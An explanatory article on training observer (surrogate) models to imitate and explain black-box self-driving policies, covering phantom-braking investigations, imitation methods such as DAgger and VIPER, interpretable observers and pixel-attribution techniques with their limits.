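# Explaining black-box driving policies by training observer models

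## What an observer model is and what it is meant to explain

An observer model is a second model that researchers train to reproduce the decisions of a driving policy, so that people can study the copy and learn something about why the original makes those decisions. The driving policy is the function that converts camera images or a description of the scene into steering, speed or a planned trajectory. In much current research this function is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it produces a given output.

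Suppose a car's driving software brakes hard on a clear highway. An engineer investigating the incident has the camera log and the commands the software sent to the brakes, but nothing that shows why the software responded to those images by braking.

Tesla drivers reported this kind of braking often enough that NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, kept an investigation of 695,000 cars open for more than four years. A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The agency found no collisions. Reports fell to three in the first half of 2026, and the agency closed the investigation that June without ruling out a defect. Some of the field data correlated with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but that is a pattern across the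 fleet, and the closing summary doesn't explain any individual braking event.

A letter that NHTSA (2024) sent to Tesla midway through its investigation shows what an outside investigator can ask for. For each incident, the agency requested the speed before and after, the average and peak deceleration, any video, the data logs and the "target detected during event". It also asked whether automatic emergency braking had fired, because different parts of a car can cause the same lurch. (*Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports a legal complaint by eleven drivers in France, where emergency braking is the suspected cause.) These records show what happened, but they don't settle whether the car would have braked without the shadow.

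### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

A policy is a black box when people cannot read its inner workings, either because the manufacturer denies access or because the network is opaque despite full access. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Machine Theory of Mind* that it is hard to tell what patterns a network exploits even with a complete description of its weights. Older self-driving systems were less opaque because they split the work into perception, planning and control, and an engineer could look at what passed between the modules. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, describe the move from those pipelines to single networks that learn the whole transformation from sensor data to steering angle and throttle.

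A post-hoc explanation of a policy is produced after training, without redesigning the policy. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that gives, in an intelligible way, a reason or part of a reason for an outcome. In its motivating example, which comes from the International Telecommunication Union, an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses, so any information about the cause has to come from the car.

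Zablocki and colleagues cite a more demanding standard from Doshi-Velez and Kortz, that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases ended differently. For the braking car, the engineer wants to know which part of the picture mattered, whether the car would have held its speed without the shadow, and why it passed the same spot yesterday without slowing.

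An observer model is meant to provide these answers by imitating the policy. The engineer collects inputs and the policy's outputs for them, then trains a second model to give the same outputs. If the policy maps an input x to an action π(x), the observer g should give g(x) ≈ π(x) on the inputs that matter. Most papers call g a surrogate or a student.

Training g helps explain π only if g is easier to read than π. A small decision tree is easy to read because anyone can follow its branches. One branch might lead to braking when speed is high, no vehicle is ahead and a dark band crosses the lane. Alternatively, g can be a network as opaque as the policy but with one readable part built in, such as a mask, which is a learned map that keeps some regions of the image and suppresses the rest.

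An observer's fit is how closely its outputs match the policy's. Many papers call this fidelity, which can be confusing because Zablocki and colleagues use that word for a stronger property, whether an explanation accurately depicts the internal process that led to the decision. They add that post-hoc explanations, which their makers may have tuned to persuade users, are not guaranteed to have this property.

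The other raw material is the attribution signal, a score for each pixel, object or feature for how much it contributed to an output of the policy. For example, *TuringPAI* (2026) used a gradient method called Integrated Gradients to score the pixels of seven camera views for their contribution to the planned trajectory in two versions of its model. In a comparison by eye, both versions drew on broadly similar objects, but the scores for one tended to be concentrated more tightly around key objects and less on sky and buildings.

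Attribution for full planners, which output a whole path, is fairly new. According to *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), earlier attribution-based explanations in driving dealt with simplified models that only pick a class, such as "stop" or "go". An engineer can inspect an attribution signal directly or use it to train an observer.

### Logs, queries and weights

How much an observer can learn depends on how much access its makers have to the policy. Research on auditing AI systems, which is not specific to cars, distinguishes several levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds weights, internal activations, gradients and the right to fine-tune, and many levels fall between the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*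 (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the least an auditor should have.

The engineer with the camera log has less than that. She holds recordings and has no way to put a new question to the policy. (The vocabulary is unhelpful here: "black-box access" is a good deal more than people facing a black box often get.)

When only logs are available, the observer's training data is limited to situations the car encountered. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, built an observer this way from 830 driving records in nuScenes, a public dataset of urban scenes of about twenty seconds each. Their method comes from *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which developed it for agents whose policy nobody can inspect.

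The researchers translated each moment into eleven plain-language features, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian is ahead, and each command into a labelled manoeuvre, such as braking or turning left. States became the nodes of a graph, with edges that give the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The researchers listed by hand the desires that might explain the driving, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and computed the probability that the car would fulfil each desire from each state. They counted an intention as present when this probability was at least 0.5. By this measure, they could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, and in those cases the expected probability of fulfilment was 92.0%.

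In one of their scenes, a car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in without signalling, and the car brakes almost to a standstill. Anyone watching can see why, but the observer model could not explain it. When the researchers queried the graph about braking at that moment, the best explanation it returned was that braking had a 0.2 probability of raising the intention to change lanes to the left by 0.008. Accelerating to the right, which the car did not do, had the same probability of raising another intention by 0.411. Montese and colleagues suspect the problem was their list of desires, which did not include avoiding an obstacle or emergency braking.

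The log also had gaps. The map was missing part of a lane divider, which changed the inferred intentions in the same scene, and the dataset does not record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed they were red. It is also unclear whether the graph describes the decisions of a human driver or of the car's software, because the paper calls the car autonomous but at one point says "the driver" failed to slow down.

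Free queries in a simulator give the engineer much more information. She can render the same road with and without the shadow, run the policy on both, and add both outputs to the training set. She can also collect the policy's outputs in situations the car never reached, including those that a half-trained observer steers itself into, which matters for training by imitation. Some attribution signals become available too, because one family of methods only perturbs the input to find the parts that affect the output most (Persiani and Hellström, 2022, *The Mirror Agent Model*).

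*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. That seems too strong for a driving policy tested in a simulator, where the claim holds only as far as a rendered shadow affects the policy as a real one would.

Researchers with access to a policy's weights and gradients can train an observer on the policy's internal computations as well as its outputs. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a small network attached to a frozen trajectory planner. The network reads the planner's internal features and outputs a non-negative "pressure" for each of six rules, without changing the planned trajectory. The researchers trained it on attributions they had already computed from gradients, because computing them afresh for every rule takes repeated backward passes through the planner.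 Since this observer learns to reproduce attributions rather than driving commands, a good fit means that it agrees with the gradient method, including any faults in that method.

Access to the internals also lets researchers separate what a policy registers from what it acts on. For example, a policy could register a shadow strongly without the shadow affecting its braking. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) builds a sparse autoencoder into an end-to-end driving model. The autoencoder re-expresses the network's hidden activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the paper's example scene, ranking the features by activity gave quite a different order from ranking them by influence on the decision.

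### Other things called observers

"Observer" has no fixed meaning, and a search for the term mostly turns up other uses. In control engineering, a state observer estimates quantities that no sensor measures, using the commands sent to a machine and the readings that come back. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) uses a small neural network in a similar way, turning the last 32 observations of a craft whose thrusters may have failed into 16 numbers between 0 and 1. Supervised training makes those numbers a readable estimate of the faults but lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points. The unknown there is the machine's condition, whereas for an observer of a driving policy it is the function that chooses the commands.

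In work on legible robots, the observer is a person. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) assumes that someone watches a robot and infers which policy it is following, and it uses "observer model" to mean the robot's estimate of what that person believes. The robot then adjusts its behaviour to be easier to understand. Persiani and Hellström give results for a simulated agent that walks through tunnels and favours regions of one colour. As they raised the weight on legibility from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and the probability of getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. A post-hoc observer avoids this trade-off because it leaves the policy unchanged, but it also cannot make an obscure policy clearer.

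The closest earlier use of an observer model is by Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), who trained a network they called an observer to predict the behaviour of artificial agents in small gridworlds. The network's input included the agents' past behaviour but not their parameters or rewards. The researchers wanted it to predict many agents, including ones new to the network, and said explicitly that they were not trying to imitate them. An observer of a driving policy, by contrast, is trained to imitate a single policy.

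In their set-up, though, the observer may know more about the surroundings than the agent it watches, and then has to allow for what the agent could not see. The same problem arises with cars. The policy graph built on nuScenes used human annotations and a map. An observer with inputs like these can wrongly attribute a car's braking to a pedestrian that the car's cameras never detected.

### Where the approach sits among explainable driving methods

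The most complete overview of the field is *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024). They searched three databases in September 2023, selected 84 publications, and sorted the methods into five groups.

| Group | Where the readable part sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving algorithm is itself readable | Tree search over a few high-level manoeuvres |
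| Interpretable surrogate models | A second model approximates an opaque one | Decision tree that explains a route planner's actions |
| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks the opaque one's output | Decision tree that scores a manoeuvre for safety |
| Auxiliary explanations | The driving model puts out extra information as it runs | Attention maps |
| Interpretable validation | Readable algorithms control the surrounding agents in tests | Adversarial behaviour by other road users |

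Observer models belong in the second row, with the surrogates. The review defines a surrogate as a model that is interpretable by design and imitates an opaque algorithm to give people understandable explanations of it. The review does not apply this definition strictly. One of the ten surrogate methods it lists, by Shi and colleagues, trains a separate neural network to produce a mask over the image. The mask is interpretable, but the network that produces it is not interpretable by design. The list also includes a method that explains an object detector rather than a driving policy.

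Observer models are also hard to distinguish from monitoring. Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a reinforcement-learning policy, which is how one would make an observer, but the review classifies the work as monitoring because the tree was meant to keep the car safe.

Kuznietsov and colleagues say that surrogates can use ready-made explanation tools, but they list two drawbacks. The first is that feature attribution methods can be inconsistent, hard to interpret and incorrect. They single out SHAP, a popular technique that divides a prediction among the input features, for giving explanations that disagree with those of other methods. They also warn that importance is not causation, since one can often alter an "important" feature without changing the output. The second drawback is that surrogates give no formal safety guarantees. A surrogate only approximates the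 policy, so a proof about a surrogate decision tree covers the policy only where the two agree.

The review also says that it is difficult to quantify how faithfully a surrogate represents its parent model, which probably matters more than either earlier remark. Part of that difficulty is measurement. An engineer has to know which inputs and training signal the observer's makers used, and how well the observer fits the policy, both on recorded frames and when it drives the car itself. But a good fit may still not reveal the policy's reasons. If every phantom braking in the log happened with a low sun and a shadow across the lane, one observer could learn to brake for the shadow and another for the glare, and both would match the policy on every recorded frame. At least one of them is a mimic, a model that gives the policy's outputs while relying on different factors, and an engineer who trusts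 it will fix the wrong thing.

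## Training a model to reproduce a policy's outputs

Training an observer is mostly ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. Here the correct answer is whatever the policy did, even when that was a mistake, such as braking for no reason.

### From recordings to a trained observer

The engineer investigating the braking car should collect each of the policy's outputs before any other part of the car changes it. If emergency braking overrode the policy, the deceleration in the log came from a different system, and an observer trained on that log would reproduce a mixture of the policy and the emergency braking.

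She then chooses the observer's inputs, which can differ from the policy's. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extracted a decision tree from a deep network that plays the video game Pong. The network takes screen images as input, but the tree takes seven numbers, including the position and velocity of the ball. A branch that tests the height of the ball is far easier to follow than one that tests the brightness of a pixel. However, the tree can only use the features it is given. If a driving policy responds to shadows on the road and "shadow on the road" is not among the features, the trained tree will instead use a feature that tends to accompany shadows, such as the time of day.

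Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the observer's output moves away from the policy's. For steering, the loss is usually the squared error, (g(x) − π(x))². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to train a simple steering model for a kart-racing game. The model computed a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and the loss included a small penalty on large weights. Squared error works badly when the policy sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, in scenes that look the same to the observer. The observer minimises the loss by averaging the two, which means steering straight at the obstacle.

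For manoeuvres such as braking or changing lanes, the observer assigns a probability to each option. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the policy's choice, so the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Rare manoeuvres are a problem because if the policy brakes in one frame out of a thousand, an observer that never predicts braking is still right 99.9% of the time.

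When the policy outputs a trajectory, the loss is typically the distance between the observer's planned position and the policy's at each future moment, averaged over the plan. This displacement loss penalises half-metre errors forward and to the side equally, though the sideways error may put a wheel on the kerb.

Decision trees need a different training procedure because a branch can't be adjusted in small steps. The standard algorithm, CART, tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that makes the actions within each of the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. It then splits each group the same way until it reaches a size limit.

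Finally, the engineer should test the observer on whole held-out routes rather than random frames. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, an observer can score well by memorising the road.

### Why the policy's own driving is not enough

An observer trained this way has data only from situations that the policy encountered. When the observer drives, a small steering error puts it slightly off the policy's usual line, where it has less training data. It is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further away.

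Ross and Bagnell had earlier shown that if the observer errs with probability ε at each step in states the policy visits, its extra cost over T steps can be as high as T²ε. This is because an error can happen at any of the T steps and may spoil all the remaining steps. A model that steers five times a second makes 300 decisions in a minute. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it would make 0.3 errors on average if each error stayed isolated, but in the worst case its extra cost could be as high as that of 90 bad steps.

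Ross and colleagues saw this problem in the kart game. They recorded a human expert steering around a track that floats in space, but training the imitator on more laps did not make its kart fall off less often. The expert's laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of standing right next to one and often got stuck there.

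Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the imitator goes. For an observer of a driving policy, the loop works like this:

1. Record the policy driving and train a first observer on the pairs.
2. Let the observer drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the policy on those states, to find out what it would have done there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new observer on everything, and go back to step 2.

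After a fixed number of rounds, the researcher keeps the observer that does best on validation data. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen, but with an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice per lap after twenty. In theory, the extra loss grows with uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. The improvement is large when the expert can recover quickly, but it disappears when one mistake ruins the rest of the drive, because u is then about as large as T.

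In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared these procedures on a much larger scale, fitting about 40,000 simple models to trained networks in control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. Plain imitation of recorded behaviour did worse than DAgger on the control problems and the robots. The simple models almost always matched the networks' rewards on the control problems, but with every procedure they fell short on average on the robots and Atari games.

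If the engineer only uses the observer to explain recorded frames, plain imitation may be good enough, because the observer's errors never change the next frame. If she has only logs, she can't run DAgger, which requires querying the policy. DAgger also only adds situations that the observer's own driving leads to. These include many examples of the car drifting towards the kerb, but not necessarily the same road with the shadow removed. She would have to render those scenes and add them to the training data herself.

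### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A small decision tree cannot reproduce everything a large network does, so its designers have to decide where errors are acceptable. DAgger weights all states equally, while VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' extension of it, gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

The method uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the policy throughout. VIPER gives each state the weight

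w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the policy's own choice and the worst action available. At each round it draws the tree's training examples with probability proportional to w(s). On a straight, empty road where any small steering change is easy to correct, w(s) is low. Next to a cyclist it is high.

On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got the maximum score of 21, the same as the original network. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for that score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. A three-node VIPER tree was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. VIPER did less well on a simulated running robot, where its tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read in full, and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

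VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A more basic limit, described in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), is that some policies are a poor match for any decision tree, so a tree extracted from one performs badly.

Bastani and colleagues wanted controllers that they could formally verify, and their weighting suits that purpose better than it suits explanation. They illustrate the weighting with a small artificial problem, in which one simple policy always goes left and another always goes right. "Always left" agrees with the expert in every state it visits except one, but that one mistake leaves it with no reward. "Always right" earns nearly the full reward even though it disagrees with the expert almost everywhere. "Always left" therefore has the lower error count, while "always right" has the lower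 VIPER loss. VIPER's loss is the better choice for training a controller, but the policy it favors here is close to useless as an account of what the expert does.

Suppose a car can only brake or hold its speed, and its policy brakes on an empty road. Braking is the worse option there, so V(s) equals the lowest value of Q and VIPER gives the frame zero weight. With accurate values, VIPER would therefore drop exactly the phantom braking frames that the engineer is trying to explain. In practice, the values often come from the policy's own estimates, which presumably rated braking higher, so the frames would keep some weight.

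A driving network trained to copy human drivers may have no Q function. For networks that output probabilities, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then depends on how much more probability the network assigns to its chosen action than to the alternatives, which may or may not match how bad a wrong action would be.

### What people can read off different observers

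The conditions along a decision tree's path to an action can explain that action, and researchers have tried this in driving. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists a user study in which Omeiza and colleagues generated written explanations from a tree-based representation, with and without causal attributions, for developers and regulators.

A tree trained only on a policy's actions does not predict the expected future reward or the change in state. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TRIPLETREE*, grew a single tree that predicts both as well as the action. They score each possible split by how much it reduces the spread in each of the three quantities, using adjustable weights. The tree also stores the probability of moving from one leaf to another, so it can generate plausible paths.

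One study tested this approach on a toy vehicle that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end, using 10,000 recorded steps and decision trees of up to 200 leaves. The tree yields several kinds of explanation. One kind gives the reason for an action. For example, the vehicle accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. Another kind describes what would have changed the action, which in this case is a speed of at least 0.045, at which the vehicle would have accelerated to the left. A third kind explains a change over time. The vehicle later switched direction because its position had passed 1.48.

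These are close to the answers the engineer wants, but the claim about higher speed describes the tree. Someone has to set the speed to 0.045 and run the vehicle's policy to check whether the claim also holds for the vehicle.

Bewley and Lawry applied the same method to a simulated lunar lander, training a tree of 450 leaves on a high-scoring neural network. Plots made from the tree suggested that the network handled left and right differently, which its score alone would not have revealed. When the craft came in from the right, it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, and then had to shuffle along the ground. It also overshot when straightening up from a tilt to one side but not the other.

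Trees need meaningful features, which camera images don't supply. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead explains actions by comparing the current scene with example scenes called prototypes. Its observer converts a game screen into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to each prototype. For each action, it adds up the similarities, weighted by a learned measure of how strongly each prototype supports that action, and it picks the action with the highest total. If Mario jumps in front of a pipe, the explanation might show earlier jumps over a pipe and over a hole.

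The training loss combines cross-entropy with terms that keep the prototypes close to real screens and to other screens with the same action. The observer learned from 30,000 recorded pairs per game, without access to the game or the agent, and chose the agent's action 93% to 96% of the time in four games. At the moments when the agent changed its action, the observer agreed with it in 84% to 94% of cases. For one Mario level, merging duplicates reduced the number of prototypes from 350 to 17.

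ProtoX looks far better than VIPER in the comparison by Ragodos and colleagues. VIPER's trees agreed with the agent only 45% of the time in Pong and 31% in Seaquest, a submarine game. These results are compatible with the perfect Pong score that Bastani and colleagues reported, because the agents and features were different and Ragodos and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of ten. They also measured agreement, which VIPER's weighting sacrifices where a wrong action does little harm.

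One conclusion drawn from ProtoX goes further than the evidence allows. The researchers trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy, then fitted a ProtoX observer to it. The observer matched the fatal moment to a scene at the start of the level with no obstacles. When the researchers covered parts of that scene, only the sky seemed to affect the similarity score, so they concluded that the agent was looking only at the sky. But the observer computes that score, so the test shows which parts of the scene the observer uses, and the agent may not use the same ones. An agent that never jumps might be ignoring the screen altogether, and an observer that relies on the sky could still copy it perfectly.

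Programs are another option. Kohler and colleagues converted trees, linear models and small neural networks into plain Python with every operation written out. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, one such program computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum. They used the time to compute one action as a proxy for how hard a person would find it to work out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard the whole policy is to read.

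A person needs to follow only one path through a decision tree to explain a single decision, but must follow every path to understand the whole policy. A compact neural network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree. No type of model was best on every task. Neither measure involves a human reader, although Kohler and colleagues report that the results broadly match those of earlier user studies.

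Most people still find long lists of conditions hard to read, and a language model can turn them into sentences. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to train a decision tree on an agent's behaviour and extracted the path that led to a given action. They gave a language model this path, a description of the environment and a few worked examples. Their main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a medic and an engineer move through a grid of rooms. They had written the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the real reason for each action.

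The hardest cases were ambiguous ones, where the same move fitted more than one strategy. When the agents were exploring before doing anything else, explanations based on the tree path identified the right strategy in 90% of these cases, as judged by a human expert on 20 samples. The figure was 0% when the language model was given recorded states and actions instead of the path. The path was less helpful for identifying the exact goal, which the explanations got right 35% of the time. It could also make the language model worse at predicting the agent's next action. For agents that put rescue first and were pursuing a short-term goal, the predictions were correct 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the recorded behaviour.

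Participants in a study predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that laypeople struggle to spot facts that the language model has made up. This is a concern for the engineer, because a sentence about a shadow reads just as well when the tree has no branch for the shadow.

The network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict many agents is much harder to interpret than the observers above, but unlike them it can account for an agent's false beliefs. The researchers tested this with a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. In the original test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the gridworld, objects changed places where the agent could not see them, and the network correctly predicted that the agent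 would act as if nothing had moved. When the researchers trained the network on agents with different fields of view, it had to infer what each agent could see from that agent's past behaviour alone.

A driving policy with memory could keep braking for a pedestrian who has already left the road. An observer model that receives only the current scene can't reliably reproduce this mistake, so it would also need some of the preceding frames.

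The evidence for this approach has caveats. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) cites a criticism by Jara-Ettinger that the network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a robot experiment in which a camera-based observer predicted another robot's path better when the two had different views than when they shared one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeing what the other robot sees helps prediction.

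### A surrogate for autonomous boats

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) took the whole procedure from simulation to two real uncrewed boats, which ran SeeByte software on the Charles River in Boston. Their surrogate predicts which of six behaviours a boat is performing: waiting, travelling, surveying, holding position, travelling on a revised route or avoiding an obstacle. Its inputs are five facts about the boat's state, such as its current objective and whether it has found an obstacle.

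The researchers recorded 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions and compared five classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Time to train (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89.8% | 25.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.5% | 0.1 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 66.6% | 4.9 |
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 14.9 |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 147.9 |

The neural network was less than a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the tree, so the researchers chose the tree, with at most 15 leaves. On 1,331 examples from a real river mission, the tree's accuracy rose to 99%.

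The tree did better in the real-world trial than in simulation, which is unusual, but the trial was probably easier. The boats never had to hold position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others. The inputs also make the prediction easier. One of them describes the type of progress the boat is making, and surveying has its own progress type, so predicting the behaviour from that input is a bit like predicting a lane change from the indicator light. When the progress type lagged behind the boat's actual behaviour, the tree predicted the wrong behaviour and the system generated a false explanation to match. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that some internal state was missing from their inputs.

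The software was also easy to reproduce because it followed deterministic rules, and a company expert had sketched its behaviour as a decision tree before the researchers trained any models. A neural driving policy might not have a structure that a 15-leaf tree could capture.

### The second-black-box objection

Trees and small programs are readable, but for camera images the best imitator is often another neural network. Ragodos and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on the same pairs as ProtoX. ResNet18 agreed with the agents 95% to 99% of the time, matching ProtoX in one game and beating it in the other three. But it doesn't explain the agents' policies, because engineers can't understand it either. Ragodos and colleagues included it only to see how much accuracy ProtoX lost by using prototypes.

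The usual argument for training a second network to reproduce the policy's outputs is that the investigator has full access to it. She can inspect its weights, compute gradients, record its internal activity and run it on a million altered images overnight, without the manufacturer's permission or a car on the road. She can also use DAgger to extract a decision tree from it, with as many labelled examples as she likes.

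This is an advantage, especially when the manufacturer allows only a limited number of queries. But everything she learns this way is about the observer, and she still has to show that it applies to the policy. Bastani and colleagues found a fault in an observer that the original policy did not share. They had extracted a tree of 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified Pong, and the tree played perfectly in ordinary games. Using a formal check, they then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, although the researchers point out that it may make others.

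Probing makes this kind of error more likely, because the interesting questions are about altered scenes, which the observer has had the least training on. If the engineer can query the policy, she can run it on the same altered scene and see whether the finding holds. The observer then saves her time by suggesting which scenes are worth trying. If she has only the logs, she has no way to check the observer's answer.

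## Attribution signals from driving policies and how they are checked

When the car brakes on an empty road, the engineer wants separate scores for how much the shadow, the glare and everything else in the picture contributed to the braking. Several methods produce such attribution scores, but they can disagree about the same frame, so she needs to check the scores before she relies on them or trains an observer on them.

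### Three ways to compute a score

The cheapest method is the gradient. If f(x) is the policy's output for an input with parts x₁, x₂ and so on, the score for part i is

∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives a score for every pixel, but this requires the policy's weights. Without them, the engineer would have to nudge each pixel separately and run the policy again.

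Perturbation methods remove a part of the input and measure what happens:

f(x) − f(x without part i).

Removing part of an image to test its importance only requires queries to the policy. The removed part must be replaced with something else, such as grey or a blur, and the choice of replacement can affect the score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. They measure what a part adds in every possible combination with the others. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, describe the calculation as

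Rᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(x_S with i) − f(x_S) ],

where N is the number of parts, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, and x_S is the input with only the parts in S kept. This too needs only queries, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra part. Letzgus and colleagues say the exact calculation becomes infeasible for most problems beyond 15 or 20 parts, so researchers usually sample the combinations.

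Suppose a policy's braking in m/s² is f = 4 × min(1, s + g), where s and g are the strengths of shadow and glare from 0 to 1. Either one at full strength causes braking of 4, and both together cause no more. In a frame with both at full strength, the gradient is zero for each, because weakening either one slightly leaves the braking at 4. Removing either one entirely also changes nothing, because the other is enough by itself. The Shapley value is 2 for each, the average of the 4 it adds to a scene with neither and the 0 it adds to a scene that already has the other.

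Integrated Gradients gets the same answer here with far fewer calculations. It starts from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, moves in small steps towards the real one and adds up the gradients on the way:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives 2. Letzgus and colleagues warn that the method covers only the line between the baseline and the input, so it can miss important behaviour elsewhere. It also requires the model's weights. An engineer who has only logs can't compute any of these scores for the policy.

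### Why steering is harder to attribute than a class

For a policy that chooses between classes such as "stop" and "go", a natural point of comparison is where its choice would flip. Shi, Li and colleagues use this in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* for a model with three lane-change options. An option with a probability below one third cannot be the model's top choice, so they search for a baseline input that lowers the chosen option's probability to about 0.3.

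A steering angle has no such threshold. Letzgus and colleagues argue that whoever asks for the explanation has to supply a reference value. In their example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 in an auction. If the question is why the price was 1,100 and not zero, both bidders get roughly half the credit. If the reference is instead the seller's base price of 1,000, the higher bidder gets all of it. Similarly, if a car steers 10 degrees left to get around a parked car on a bend that needs only 8, a comparison with zero mostly credits the bend, while a comparison with 8 degrees would pick out the parked car.

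The sign of a score is also harder to interpret. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, points out that masking an important feature in a regression model can move the output either up or down. Two objects that push the steering in opposite directions can both matter a great deal even though the car goes straight. A planned trajectory consists of many numbers, so someone also has to decide how to combine them into one.

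### Shifting the salient regions in PilotNet

NVIDIA trained the neural network PilotNet to steer from front-camera images by imitating human drivers. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues looked for the parts of the image that determined PilotNet's steering.

Unlike the methods above, the researchers' map was built from activations, which measure how strongly units inside the network respond. PilotNet's five convolutional layers scan the image for patterns, and each produces a stack of maps showing where its patterns occur. The researchers averaged the maps in each layer. They then enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated these two steps with each lower layer until the result was the size of the input image. Because of the multiplication, a region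 was bright in the result only if it was active in every layer.

The bright regions looked sensible and included lane markings, the bases of cars, and the grass at the edge of a road. On a street without lane markings, the map highlighted the parked cars. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

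To test whether these regions controlled the steering, Bojarski and colleagues divided each image into a salient part and a background. The salient part contained every pixel above a brightness threshold on the map, plus a margin of 30 pixels. They shifted each part sideways in turn, keeping the other still, and ran PilotNet on the results. Shifting the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the entire image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

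This is good evidence that PilotNet steered mainly by something in the salient part, but weaker evidence that the map is right in its details. All the salient regions moved together, so the test cannot show that the construction vehicle mattered. The researchers set the margin by trial, and 30 pixels could be wide enough to include a lane marking that the map had missed. They also didn't test an alternative map, such as one that highlights every sharp edge, which might have done just as well.

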